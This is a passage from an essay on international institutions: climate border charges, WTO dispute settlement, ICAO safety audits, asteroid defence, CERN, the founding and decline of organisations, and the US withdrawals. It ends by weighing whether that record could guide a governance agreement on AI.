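But the charge has also provoked a backlash. In September 2026 the World Trade Organization set up a panel to hear Russia's complaint that the charge breaks trade rules (Garg, 2026, *The EU CBAM is taken to the WTO*). Developing countries objected to the charge again in Antalya, and Euronews' *Europe's climate tax risks opening a new trade war with India* (2026) warned that the conflict could worsen. The charge is less than a year old, so it is too early to say which response will prevail.

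### If early action makes later action cheaper

The political scientist Thomas Hale thinks free riding is at most part of the problem. His theory of "catalytic cooperation", published in 2020, starts from three facts. Cutting emissions often brings local benefits, such as cleaner air. Some countries, cities and companies want to act much more than others. Early action also makes it cheaper for others to follow, because manufacturers get better at making wind turbines and batteries as they produce more. On this theory, an institution should help the willing to start and let others join as costs fall, which is close to how the Paris Agreement works.

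A simple example shows when this would succeed. Ten countries value clean power for themselves at 10, 9, 8 and so on down to 1, and it costs 10 at first. The country that values it most just breaks even, so suppose it goes ahead. If each purchase lowers the cost by 1, the second country then breaks even too, and so on until all ten have switched without any penalty. If each purchase lowers the cost by only 0.5, the second country would pay 9.5 for something it values at 9, so the process stops after one. A subsidy of 0.5 would bring in the second country, but the third would then need 1 and the fourth 1.5.

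Solar power fits the first case well. In a prisoner's dilemma, Germany's subsidies would look like a mistake, because German households paid for panels that mainly helped the rest of the world. Michaël Aklin and Matto Mildenberger go further than Hale and argue that governments' climate policies depend mostly on domestic conflict between industries that would gain from them and industries that would lose. If they are right, penalties for free riders would often fail to address the main obstacle, which is opposition at home.

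This is the best explanation of what has gone right since 2015, but it doesn't cover everything. Carbon dioxide from cement and aircraft fuel and methane from cattle are still expensive to cut. Countries that export oil lose from the switch to clean energy however cheap solar panels become. Falling demand also makes fossil fuels cheaper for the remaining buyers. Even if the theory is right, costs may not fall fast enough to keep warming below a given level.

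### Treaties for one gas or one industry

Barrett proposes that countries negotiate separate agreements on particular gases and industries instead of one treaty for all emissions, and design each so that joining becomes more attractive as others join. Barrett and Dannenberg's main example was the planned limits on HFCs, which governments adopted in Kigali four months later. That one amendment could avoid up to 0.5°C of warming by 2100, although HFCs make up only a few per cent of today's emissions. Unlike the Paris Agreement, it also includes a trade ban.

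But most emissions come from burning fossil fuels, which no such treaty covers. Technology agreements might cut some of these emissions, for example by requiring new steel plants to use a clean process, much as the standards for tankers reduced oil pollution.

Shipping should be one of the easier cases. It produces about 3% of greenhouse gas emissions, and a port can inspect any ship that calls, so a shipowner can't escape the rules by registering in a country that stayed out. In April 2025 members of the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, approved a draft "Net-Zero Framework" by 63 votes to 16. The draft set a limit on emissions from ships' fuel and a price on emissions above that limit.

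The framework still needed formal adoption. Before the vote that October, the United States threatened the framework's supporters with tariffs, port fees and visa restrictions, and members voted 57 to 49 to postpone the decision for a year. Trade threats can evidently hinder a climate agreement as well as help one.

The next attempt ended on 4 December 2026 without a vote. The United States and Saudi Arabia opposed any compulsory carbon price, while the EU and some Pacific states supported one, according to MarineLink's *IMO Talks End Without Decision on Shipping Carbon Price* (2026). The American alternative is a voluntary reward scheme that would count liquefied natural gas as an eligible fuel. Most countries still backed the core of the framework, according to World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026).

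Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) reports that members did agree on an outline for a new text, which weakens the earlier measures. The rules would take effect in 2029, two years later than planned, and ships would first have to comply in 2030. *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty* (Gao, 2026) reports that the IMO's head, Arsenio Dominguez, defended the decision not to force a vote. Members will have to write guidelines and set up checks together afterwards, which he thought would be harder if they were divided. That is a reasonable argument for waiting, but waiting also gives the countries that least want a rule a strong say in how much it will require.

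## Problems where cooperation pays each country: trade, aviation, asteroid defence and shared science

A country benefits from a safer climate whether or not it helped pay for it, so it is tempted to free ride. Free riding is less tempting where members can deny rule-breakers a benefit, such as access to their markets. It is also less tempting where each country wants to use the same standard as the others, or where one country gains enough from a good to supply it alone. Trade, civil aviation and asteroid defence each come close to one of these cases, though none fits perfectly.

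### How retaliation holds tariffs down

A large country can gain by taxing imports, because foreign sellers who need its market cut their prices to absorb part of the tax. But the tax hurts the sellers more than it helps the country. For example, a tariff might gain the country 2 units a year and cost its trading partner 3.

| | B keeps tariffs low | B raises tariffs |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps tariffs low** | A gets 0, B gets 0 | A gets −3, B gets 2 |
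| **A raises tariffs** | A gets 2, B gets −3 | A gets −1, B gets −1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, but the victim gains by punishing the cheat. If A raises its tariffs, B can improve its payoff from −3 to −1 by raising its own tariffs on A, without having to harm any other country. By contrast, countries that stop cutting emissions to punish a deserter also hurt themselves. If B takes a year to respond, A gains 2 in the first year and loses 1 in each later year, so A ends up worse off than if it had kept its promise if its tariffs last more than three years.

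In 1947, 23 countries used this logic to exchange tariff cuts. Each also had to offer its lowest ordinary tariff to every other member, a rule called most-favoured-nation treatment. The World Trade Organization (WTO), which took over in 1995, added a court-like process for settling disputes. A panel hears a complaint, and the loser can appeal. If the loser still won't change its policy, the winner may retaliate by up to the amount the breach costs it. The limit matters because both sides in a trade fight usually believe the other cheated first.

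The threat of retaliation is often enough, which fits Poirier and Hoffman's finding that trade treaties bring measurable progress. In late 2003 the WTO ruled against American steel tariffs, the EU prepared to tax about $2.2 billion of American goods, and President Bush lifted the tariffs within weeks. In April 2026, after Indonesia had asked to retaliate against EU rules on biofuel made from palm oil, the EU changed the rules to comply with a WTO ruling, according to the European Union's *EU Statements as Delivered at the Regular DSB Meeting* (2026). Small countries have much less leverage. Antigua and Barbuda won a case against the United States over online gambling, and in 2007 arbitrators let it withhold benefits worth $21 million a year, but the United States did not back down.

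### Trade without a court of appeal

The WTO's Appellate Body normally has seven members and needs three to hear a case. The United States refused to approve replacements as members' terms ended. Only one member remained in December 2019 and left a year later, according to *Developments around the WTO Appellate Body*, by Japan's trade ministry (METI).

The American government argues that the WTO's Appellate Body invented obligations that members had never accepted, and says it has identified 56 examples. In November 2026, 132 members proposed for the 102nd time that appointments to the body restart, and the United States again refused, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026).

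A panel's ruling has no force while an appeal is pending, so a government that loses can now block the ruling by appealing to a body with no judges. Lawyers call this an appeal into the void. *Into the Void* (Naidu, 2026) describes one that the United States made after a panel ruled in January 2026 against its clean-energy tax credits for using American-made parts. But the system hasn't stopped completely. *Appeals after the Appellate Body* (Pahis, 2024) found that between 2020 and 2022 some governments took their appeals to arbitration and others chose not to appeal.

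Trade has held up better than the court. The WTO reports that the share of world trade on most-favoured-nation terms fell from 80% in 2024 to about 72% in early 2026. Kommersant's *Торговые ограничения охватывают 21,3% мирового импорта* (2026) reports that import restrictions now cover $5.4 trillion of goods, or 21.3% of world imports. Yet the World Bank's *Global trade growth in 2026* projects that trade will grow by 4.6% this year.

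That growth is weak evidence that the rules still work. The WTO reports that chips and other goods for artificial intelligence accounted for 42% of the growth in goods trade in 2025, and that most new tariffs exempt the key ones. Governments' response to the new tariffs is better evidence. The WTO's *Large increase in new tariffs but also measures to ease global trade* (2025) found that members were pursuing dialogue more than retaliation.

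The lack of appeal judges probably isn't the main cause of the new tariffs, which surged when American policy changed in 2025, five years after appeals stopped. A working court might not have prevented them, since a country as large as the United States can withstand most retaliation. The loss of the court matters more for smaller countries, which could once get a final ruling against a stronger trading partner.

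### Common rules for aircraft

Pilots landing in a foreign country need its runway lights, radio procedures and maps to follow a pattern they already know. A country that invented its own system would gain little and lose traffic, so governments had little trouble agreeing on common rules. They signed a convention in Chicago in 1944 and set up the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), now a UN agency with 193 members. ICAO maintains over 12,000 standards and recommended practices. Its governing council adopts a standard by a two-thirds vote, and a member that can't follow one has to tell the others how its rules differ.

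Countries find enforcing the rules at home less attractive than agreeing on them, because inspectors cost money every year and the crash they might prevent may never happen. ICAO therefore began auditing every member in 1999. Its audits between 2022 and 2024 used a list of 790 questions on matters such as a country's laws, inspector training and accident investigations. A country's score is the percentage of applicable questions on which it is rated satisfactory.

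ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach* gives results for 159 countries, whose average score rose from 62.5% in 2014 to 68.7% in 2024. ICAO says countries tend to improve with each audit, but while scores rose by an average of 21 points in 50 cases, they fell by an average of 15 points in 39. Countries do better at passing aviation laws (78%) than at fixing safety problems they already know about (57%).

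ICAO can't ground an airline, but governments can refuse to let in airlines from countries with poor safety oversight. Under the Chicago Convention, a government must accept another country's safety certificates if that country meets ICAO's minimum standards, but can reject them if it doesn't. The FAA, the American aviation regulator, publishes a list of which countries meet the standards. When it downgraded Mexico in 2021, Mexican airlines could keep their existing flights to the United States but couldn't add any, and American airlines had to stop selling seats on Mexican flights under their own names. The FAA also offered experts to help Mexico fix the problems, according to its *Federal Aviation Administration Announces Results of Mexico's Safety Assessment*. Mexico regained the higher rating in 2023. Help and the threat of lost business worked together, as they did in the ozone treaty.

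### How much of the safety record is ICAO's

Flying has become much safer, as figures in MIT News' *Study: Flying keeps getting safer* show.

| Period | Risk of death per passenger boarding |
|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 1 in 350,000 |
| 1978–1987 | 1 in 750,000 |
| 1988–1997 | 1 in 1.3 million |
| 1998–2007 | 1 in 2.7 million |
| 2008–2017 | 1 in 7.9 million |
| 2018–2022 | 1 in 13.7 million |

Fatal air accidents are now so rare that one year's figures are little evidence of a trend in safety. There were four in 2025, down from ten the year before, but deaths rose from 296 to 387 because one crash killed 260 people, according to ICAO's *Our latest Safety Report spotlights aviation's progress and its most urgent challenge*. IATA (2026), the airlines' association, compiles its own figures and counted eight fatal accidents in 2025.

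ICAO compares the number of fatal accidents since 1999 with the number expected if the accident rate had stayed at its 1975–1999 low. It attributes the difference to its audits, better technology and other causes. But the comparison assumes that safety would have stopped improving in 1999, although the risk had been roughly halving every decade.

A fairer comparison is with the earlier trend. The risk fell by a factor of 3.7 in the two decades before 1988–1997. At that pace, it would have been about 1 in 4.8 million in 2008–2017. The actual risk was 1 in 7.9 million, which is 39% lower. On this rough calculation, the audits can account for at most that 39%, which also includes the effects of every other change since 1999, such as better systems for warning pilots about nearby mountains and aircraft. But the calculation could understate ICAO's contribution, because safety might have improved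 more slowly without audits, and ICAO's older standards probably contributed to the earlier fall.

Spence, in *International standardization compliance in aviation*, found that countries that comply more with ICAO's standards have lower fatality rates, whatever their wealth. This doesn't show that compliance prevents deaths, because a well-run government may both comply more and have safer aviation without one causing the other.

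So no credible percentage exists. ICAO probably deserves little of the credit for recent progress in the United States and Europe, whose regulators and aircraft makers lead the field. Arnold Barnett, who co-wrote the study of boarding risks, credits technology, training and American agencies. ICAO's audits probably matter more in countries with weak regulators, where the risk per boarding is still 36.5 times as high as in the safest group. ICAO has also made it far easier for airlines to fly between countries, a benefit that accident rates don't measure.

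### Finding and deflecting asteroids

The United States supplies much of the world's defence against asteroids. NASA set out in 1998 to find 90% of the near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre wide, which could cause a global catastrophe. Astronomers have now found over 95% of them, and none of those found is on course to hit the Earth in the next century. In 2005 Congress told NASA to find 90% of those at least 140 metres wide by 2020, but by 2025 astronomers had found less than half. In a review of Barrett's *Why Cooperate?*, Anomaly (2009) expects countries to undersupply goods that depend on the single best effort unless they coordinate, and the missed deadline fits that view.

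NASA tested a way to deflect an asteroid on 26 September 2022 by crashing its DART spacecraft into Dimorphos, a harmless asteroid about 150 metres wide that orbits a larger one. Dimorphos had taken 11 hours and 55 minutes to complete an orbit, and the collision shortened this by 33 minutes. NASA had defined success as any reduction over 73 seconds. Rock thrown backwards by the impact pushed the asteroid harder than the spacecraft alone could have. The mission cost about $325 million.

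The collision changed the asteroid's speed by about 2.7 millimetres a second. Over ten years, that would move an asteroid about 850 km. A push along its direction of travel also changes how long it takes to circle the Sun, which roughly triples the shift to about 2,600 km. The Earth's radius is about 6,400 km, so an asteroid of this size heading for the middle of the planet would need one such push about 25 years before impact, or several pushes later. Early detection is therefore at least as important as the spacecraft.

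### The warning about 2024 YR4

A NASA-funded telescope in Chile discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024, two days after it had passed the Earth. It is about 60 metres wide, three times the width of the one that exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk in 2013 and injured more than 1,500 people. According to *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4* (Borzych 2025), a review for NASA, the first estimate of 2024 YR4's chance of hitting the Earth in December 2032 was about 0.05%.

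By 29 January the chance had reached 1.3%. The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN), a group of observatories set up on the UN's recommendation and coordinated by NASA, has agreed to issue a warning at 1%. It therefore notified the UN, which passed the warning to its members. The chance peaked at 3.1% on 18 February. Six days later, IAWN's *Final Notification* (2025) put it at 0.004%.

Such a rise and sudden fall is normal for a false alarm. At first, astronomers know only that the asteroid will pass somewhere within a long strip of space. If the strip is 100 Earths long and includes the Earth, and the asteroid is equally likely to pass through any part of it, the chance of a hit is 1%. If better measurements shorten the strip to 32 Earths and the Earth is still inside, the chance rises to 3.1%. Once the strip no longer includes the Earth, the chance drops to almost nothing.

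The network had useful backups. At least 63 observatories and other instruments contributed observations, and three centres calculated the risk independently. Wildfires forced one of the centres, at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California, to shut down its server. Scientific American's *A Near-Miss with a City-Killer Asteroid Highlights Gaps in Earth's Defenses* quotes a member of the network's steering committee saying that countries on poor terms discussed the threat together.

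But they only had to share information, and deflecting the asteroid would have been harder to agree on. The places it might have hit stretched from the eastern Pacific across northern South America and the Atlantic to Africa and beyond, according to IAWN's *Potential for Impact of Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 on 22 December 2032* (2025). Barrett's argument that somebody would pay works best for an asteroid that threatens everyone, but the United States and Europe would have been paying mainly to protect other people. A push that was too weak could also have moved the impact from one country to another, and no international body has the authority to decide who should take that risk.

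### How CERN shares its costs

CERN, a particle physics laboratory near Geneva, does research that costs more than most countries would pay alone. Twelve European states founded it in 1954, and it had 25 members by 2025. Each member's share of the budget depends on its national income, so governments do not have to bargain over every bill. Germany pays about a fifth, or 240 million Swiss francs if the budget is 1.2 billion.

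CERN's convention rules out military work and requires the laboratory to publish its results, so countries that pay nothing can still use its discoveries. Members pay anyway, partly for benefits that outsiders mostly don't get, such as contracts for their companies, jobs for their scientists and a vote on what to build. These benefits don't always seem worth the price. Spain, for example, left in 1969, though it rejoined in 1983.

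The United States started building a more powerful collider in Texas, mostly with its own money, but Congress cancelled it in 1993 after spending about $2 billion. CERN's members kept paying for theirs, and physicists used it to find the Higgs boson in 2012. This single comparison is weak evidence, because the Texas project had gone far over budget, but leaving a project is harder when a government has promised other countries that it will pay. Political conflict can still break up such cooperation, as when CERN ended its agreement with Russia in 2024 because of the war in Ukraine.

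### Whether easy problems solve themselves

The institutions for common radio procedures and sharing asteroid observations succeeded largely because they asked countries to do what they already wanted to do. This is less true of trade, which suggests that countries may need an institution to cooperate even when cooperation benefits each of them. Countries had the same reasons to avoid a tariff war in 1930 as they did after the Second World War, but that year the United States raised its tariffs and others retaliated. World trade lost about two-thirds of its value in the next few years, though the Depression was the main cause. The postwar rules gave governments a way to lower tariffs together and to punish a cheat without starting another general tariff war.

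Some of the methods carry over to harder problems, because negotiators can make a benefit they control conditional on helping to provide a good they can't withhold. The ozone treaty did this with its trade ban, and aviation regulators do it with access to airports. It works if the likely rule-breaker values the benefit more than breaking the rule. Mexico's airlines wanted American routes, but North Korea's government accepted years of sanctions to keep its nuclear weapons.

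Aviation can also tolerate a good deal of failure. The average country scores 69% in ICAO's audits, yet flying is still very safe because aircraft makers, airlines and foreign regulators catch many of the problems that a weak government misses. By contrast, a single breach could defeat a ban on making a catastrophic pathogen.

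## When institutions are founded and how they decline

A ban on a catastrophic pathogen would have to work before anyone released the pathogen. But governments founded many of the best-known institutions only after a disaster, and some people conclude that governments won't act without one.

### Institutions that followed disasters

The world wars are the strongest evidence that disasters lead governments to found international institutions. The League of Nations followed the first and the United Nations the second. *Death of international organizations* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, 2018) traced 561 intergovernmental organisations founded between 1815 and 2005 and found that foundings rose sharply just after each war. But the wars had also destroyed many older organisations, so governments were replacing what they had lost as well as applying lessons from the wars. In 1945 the United States was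 also rich enough to pay for much of the rebuilding. Governments might build fewer institutions after a disaster that left no country able to lead in this way.

A near miss can be enough to prompt countries to create an institution. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the American and Soviet leaders waited hours for each other's messages to arrive and be decoded. The following June, the two countries agreed to set up the hotline, a direct teletype link between Washington and Moscow. They first used it in a serious crisis during the Arab–Israeli war of 1967.

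After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, the Soviet government said nothing in public for two days, until a Swedish power station had detected the fallout. Five months later, IAEA members adopted two conventions. One requires a country to tell others promptly about an accident that could spread radiation across borders, and the other organises emergency help.

In both cases officials already had a plan. The United States had proposed better communication links six months before the missile crisis, and the IAEA had published guidelines on reporting accidents and giving help in the two years before Chernobyl. The shock mainly persuaded governments to adopt these plans. The agreements that came quickly also required little of governments, and neither of the 1986 conventions makes a reactor safer. A treaty on the safety of nuclear power stations took until 1994, and it relies on countries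 reviewing one another's reports.

A disaster doesn't guarantee an institution, either. Hiroshima made the danger of nuclear weapons vivid, but the Baruch Plan failed within two years. More than six years after COVID-19 appeared, countries still can't sign the Pandemic Agreement. Such cases are easy to overlook if we start from successful institutions and look back for a disaster, since almost anything founded in the late 1940s followed a world war.

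### Agreements made before the harm

In 1959 twelve countries signed the Antarctic Treaty, which bans military bases, weapons tests and nuclear explosions on the continent. Seven of them claimed territory there, and the claims of Britain, Argentina and Chile overlapped. Argentine forces had fired over the heads of a British party in 1952, but there had been no war. The treaty set the claims aside without settling them, so no country had to give one up. It also lets members inspect any of one another's stations at any time. Governments could accept this because inspectors would find few military secrets in Antarctica.

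The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans nuclear weapons in orbit. Nobody had put one there, though an American nuclear test in space had disabled several satellites in 1962. The superpowers gave up little, because missiles on the ground were cheaper, more accurate and easier to control than bombs in orbit. The treaty does not provide for inspections of objects in orbit. In 2024 the United States said that Russia was developing a nuclear weapon to destroy satellites. Russia denied planning to put one in orbit, but vetoed a Security Council resolution that reaffirmed the ban.

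Early agreement was possible in these two cases largely because no army or industry yet depended on what the treaties banned. Scientists had also just spent 18 months cooperating in Antarctica, and the missile crisis had made both superpowers more willing to negotiate about space. By contrast, when Baruch spoke, the United States already had atomic bombs and the Soviet Union was working on its own. The ozone treaty is a harder case because it restricted a profitable industry before scientists had established what was causing the ozone hole.

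These examples show that institutions can be founded without a disaster. They are weaker evidence of how much early treaties achieve, since a ban on a weapon that no state much wants may change little. Such a ban can still be valuable if states later come to want the weapon, because they would have to break a treaty to get it.

### Risks that nobody has experienced

In the usual tragedy of the commons, such as overfishing, people can see the damage, learn from it and change the rules. *The Tragedy of the Uncommons* (Wiener, 2016) describes a different problem, in which people misjudge and mismanage rare catastrophes.

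Wiener gives several reasons for this. People judge how likely something is partly by how easily they can recall an example, and nobody can recall a disaster that has never happened. They also become numb to very large numbers of deaths, and may care less about a million victims than about one whose face they have seen. The threat of punishment also fails, because after a bad enough disaster there may be no court left to punish anyone.

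Some disasters are so rare that most officials never see one during their careers. If a disaster has a 1% chance of happening each year, an official has about a one-in-three chance of seeing it during a 40-year career. If the annual chance is 0.1%, that falls to 4%. At that rate, an official who spends money on prevention will almost certainly retire without being able to show that the spending achieved anything.

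Wiener expects the public to worry less than experts do about extreme risks, because experts can work from models when there are no memories to draw on. This is the reverse of the common assumption that the public panics about dangers experts consider small. Wiener thinks the best reason to act early is that nobody can learn from a final failure. Uncertainty alone is a weaker reason, since a government can often try a policy, watch what happens and correct it.

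The argument explains neglect well, but people can learn from events elsewhere. In July 1994 astronomers watched pieces of a comet strike Jupiter and leave dark marks as wide as the Earth. Four years later, NASA adopted its goal of finding most large near-Earth asteroids. Wiener also warns that precautions can create new dangers and that experts can choose the wrong priorities.

### How organisations end

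Eilstrup-Sangiovanni found that 218 of the 561 international organisations studied, or 39%, had ended by 2015. Half of those closed within 20 years of their founding. Many scholars have assumed that such organisations almost never close.

The figure overstates how often cooperation ended. Another organisation took over from 61 of the 218, and 40 merged with or joined another. Governments formally dissolved 58, and 48 faded away, which Eilstrup-Sangiovanni defines as more than ten years without activity. Four expired under their founding treaties. Those that were dissolved, faded away or expired total 110, or about a fifth of all the organisations.

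Global conflict made international organisations more likely to end. About 29% of existing organisations ended in the 1940s, compared with 5% in the 1980s. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni looked more closely at the 47 organisations that existed on the eve of the First World War and counted any that ended by 1929 as casualties of the war.

| Organisations existing in 1914 | Number | Ended by 1929 |
|---|---|---|
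| Global membership | 25 | 4 |
| European membership | 12 | 9 |
| Technical purpose | 19 | 2 |
| Economic purpose | 10 | 6 |
| Security purpose | 2 | 2 |

The rows overlap because the first two sort organisations by membership and the others by purpose. Over the full two centuries, organisations with many members also lasted longer. A wide membership may protect an organisation by giving it more sources of money and more governments that still need it in a crisis. But successful organisations attract members, so their size may partly result from their success. The pattern is discouraging for catastrophic risk because the most durable organisations set standards for things like post and telegraphs, while security organisations are more likely to end without a successor.

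Large international organisations are less likely to die than small ones. Dijkstra and Debre (2022), in *The Death of Major International Organizations*, found that 21 major organisations had died since 1815, a much lower rate than for minor ones.

### Organisations that survive without functioning

An organisation can keep its offices open and achieve almost nothing. *Life, Death, or Zombie?* (Gray 2018) calls such organisations "zombies". It examined 70 organisations that were supposed to promote free trade among their members, using data from 1948 to 2013. About 52% were alive, 38% were zombies and 10% were dead, though Gray scored each organisation year by year and some moved between groups.

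Gray classified them using a standard model that predicts trade between two countries from the size of their economies, the distance between them and links such as a common language. An organisation counted as alive if it met at least once a year and its members traded at least as much as predicted. It counted as a zombie if it still met but its members traded less than predicted.

This is a rough test because the model is fitted to average trade, so many pairs of countries will fall below its prediction whatever their organisations do. The test can also miss useful work outside trade. The Economic Community of West African States, for example, did little for trade but later ran peacekeeping missions. The exact share of zombies is therefore less reliable than the general finding that many organisations that formally exist do very little.

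Gray found that organisations were more likely to be alive if their staff could act independently and worked somewhere attractive. Gray measured attractiveness by the extra pay that the American government gives its diplomats for hardship, which ranged from nothing in Brussels to 50% in Freetown, Sierra Leone. Good staff probably help, but a city with high hardship pay may also be in a region where war or poverty makes cooperation harder.

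In a policy brief from August 2026, Gray suggests comparing an organisation's meetings and activities with its own past levels to distinguish a temporary lull from stagnation or real decline. This avoids the trade model, but frequent meetings and activities are still only weak evidence of results.

### The gridlock thesis

Thomas Hale, David Held and Kevin Young argued in their 2013 book *Gridlock* that the institutions founded after 1945 had become victims of their own success. By keeping the peace and opening up trade, they helped more countries grow rich and depend on one another. This created problems that the same institutions could not handle, for four reasons:

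- More powerful countries have to agree to a deal.
- Old rules, such as the Security Council veto, protect the countries that benefit from them.
- The remaining problems are harder and reach further into domestic life.
- Many overlapping bodies compete for money and authority.

The number of powers that must consent can greatly affect whether a proposal passes. If each power has an independent 80% chance of agreeing, a proposal that needs three powers passes about half the time, and one that needs eight passes 17% of the time. World trade talks fit this pattern. The 23 countries that negotiated tariff cuts in 1947 finished within months, but the round that began in 2001 with over 140 members never produced a full agreement.

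The political scientist Daniel Drezner replied that the system had worked when it mattered most. After the financial crisis of 2008, governments avoided a tariff war like that of the 1930s and gave the International Monetary Fund far more money to lend. Hale and Held also studied the exceptions in a 2017 book, *Beyond Gridlock*, and described ways around the obstacles, such as coalitions of willing governments and cities. Countries have continued to reach new agreements, including a treaty to protect life in the high seas that was adopted in 2023 and took effect in January 2026.

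Critics also question whether international cooperation used to work better. The Cold War blocked the Security Council for decades, and *Life, Death, Inertia, Change* (2020) argues that current setbacks look less unusual when compared with the full history of these organisations. The gridlock thesis is hard to test because nobody has a good count of the agreements that governments needed but failed to reach in each period. It explains stalemates in large consensus-based bodies fairly well. But the ozone treaty's almost 200 members agreed in 2016 to control HFCs, so a large membership alone doesn't cause gridlock.

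### The American withdrawals

On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump ordered the United States to leave both the WHO and the Paris Agreement. In the WHO order, he criticised the organisation's handling of COVID-19, its failure to reform and its lack of independence from its members, and complained that the United States paid far more than China. In the Paris order, he said that such agreements did not reflect American values and sent taxpayers' money to countries that did not need or deserve it. The WHO exit took effect on 22 January 2026, and the Paris exit five days later.

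In the same month, the administration announced plans to leave 66 other international bodies that it considered contrary to American interests, including the 1992 climate convention and the IPCC. *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026) points out that only a handful of the 66 are formal intergovernmental organisations, of which the United States belongs to about 90. Many of the others are forums, funds or programmes, and some don't have countries as members at all. The United States is staying in the UN itself and the World Bank, where it has the most power, but is due to leave UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, for the third time on 31 December 2026.

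The WHO has suffered most visibly. 林 (2026), in *美正式撤出WHO引爆預算崩盤 北京高調喊捐5億美元恐淪空頭支票*, reports that the WHO cut its 2026–2027 budget from $5.3 billion to $4.2 billion, or 21%, and lost 2,371 of the 9,401 staff it had at the start of 2025. It also cut its headquarters departments from 76 to 34. The American exit accounts for only part of this, because other donors also cut their contributions. China promised an extra $500 million over five years, but 林 found no record of payment 17 months later. Even if China paid in full, $100 million a year would replace less than a fifth of the cut.

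Some programmes depended almost entirely on American money. In March 2025 the WHO warned that its network of more than 700 measles and rubella laboratories might have to close, because the United States had paid the whole cost, about $8 million a year. The WHO's head, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, called 2025 the hardest year in its history. By September 2026, according to RIA Novosti, he denied that the WHO was in crisis and promised that there would be no new wave of cuts.

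The effects on climate policy are harder to measure. The United States cancelled about $4 billion that it had promised to the Green Climate Fund, which helps poorer countries. UNEP projects that the exit will add 0.1°C of warming, but much of the change in American policy might have happened even if the country had stayed in the agreement.

### What happens after a member leaves

Countries have long withdrawn from international institutions. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas counted 387 withdrawals between 1914 and 2022, or three to four a year, with no recent rise. They found that about half of the countries that left later came back, and they see leaving mainly as a bargaining tactic. In 2018 the United States threatened to quit the Universal Postal Union, won better terms on postal charges and stayed. By some counts, governments carry out only about 10% of such threats.

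In *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?*, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024) studied 532 organisations and found no general link between withdrawals and organisations' deaths. However, the exit of a founding member raised the risk of death about fivefold, while the exit of an economically powerful member was associated with survival. They suggest that after a powerful state leaves, the remaining members may unite or carry out reforms, or the state may return.

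The United States was both a founder of the WHO and its most powerful member, so the two results conflict in its case. Neither result is very secure. Only about 0.7% of organisations die in a typical year, so one would expect fewer than one death in the year after 100 exits by powerful states, and seeing none would be unremarkable. The result for founders is probably based on only a few deaths, although tests over longer periods gave mostly similar results.

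Sometimes one country's exit does lead others to leave. After Britain left the UN's industrial development agency in 2012, eight other countries followed over the next five years. The agency still exists, but with less money and fewer members.

### Designs that can survive the loss of a leader

An organisation is safer if it does not depend on one country's money. UNESCO lost more than a fifth of its regular budget when the United States stopped paying in 2011, and then found other donors. By 2025 the United States supplied only about 8% of UNESCO's total budget, so the latest US exit should hurt less. The WHO's members decided in 2022 to rely more on compulsory dues and less on voluntary contributions, but they had barely begun when the United States, the largest donor, left.

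Institutions that charge their users are better protected. The European Commission of the Danube, which kept the river open to ships, collected its own fees and could borrow money, and it survived the First World War. The UN's intellectual property agency still gets most of its income from fees for patents and trademarks.

Members are also less likely to leave if they would lose something by leaving. A country outside the postal union would have to negotiate its own arrangements for foreign mail, and one outside the ozone treaty would face the treaty's trade ban. The WHO can't withhold the benefits of disease control in the same way. A notice period gives the remaining members time to find money or negotiate, though the WHO's one-year period was too short to avoid deep cuts.

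Institutions benefit from making it easy for members that leave to return. The Soviet Union and its allies left the WHO in 1949 and 1950, but the organisation treated them as inactive members rather than expelling them. When the Soviet delegation came back to the annual assembly in 1958, it proposed eradicating smallpox.

These protections work only for some kinds of cooperation. Countries can keep cutting emissions after one leaves, though with less effect, and a vaccine developed by one country can still protect others. Disease surveillance suffers more when a country leaves, because an outbreak may begin in the country that has stopped reporting. A treaty between two rivals can't survive if either leaves, however well they designed it. New START had only two members, so when Russia suspended its participation in 2023, the United States had no one to continue it with.

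## Whether the record carries over to AI

An agreement to limit AI would depend mainly on the United States and China, because their companies build nearly all of the most capable systems. Like New START, which depended on the United States and Russia, it could not survive if either main party left. Some people are still hopeful because governments have dealt with other global dangers, such as nuclear weapons and infectious diseases (Robinson and Üzümcü, 2026, *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI*). Mary Robinson is a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü headed the OPCW when it oversaw the removal of Syria's chemical stockpile.

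People who fear a catastrophe from AI mostly worry that someone will use it to design a pathogen or attack power grids, or that companies will lose control of a superintelligence, a system far more capable than people. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, add that a race between the two countries could start a war if one feared the other was about to pull ahead for good.

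### The argument from precedent

The hopeful argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. States have governed dangerous technologies through international institutions.
2. AI resembles those technologies in the respects that made this possible.
3. States can therefore govern AI in the same way.

The first premise is true of some technologies. But states also tried to govern biological weapons, and the Soviet Union still ran a huge secret programme. So it matters a great deal which technologies AI resembles, and in what respects.

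| | Nuclear weapons | Biological weapons | Ozone-destroying chemicals | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can others detect a breach? | Usually, at declared sites | Rarely | Yes, from air samples | Large data centres, but not copied models |
| Who can make it? | A few states | Many laboratories | A few companies | A few companies, with others close behind |
| Civilian value | Electricity | Medicines and vaccines | Refrigeration, with substitutes | Very wide, and hard to replace |
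| Speed of change | Slow | Moderate | Slow | Very fast |
| Agreement about the danger | High after Hiroshima | High | High by about 1990 | Low |
| Gain from cheating | Large | Doubtful | Small | Possibly decisive |

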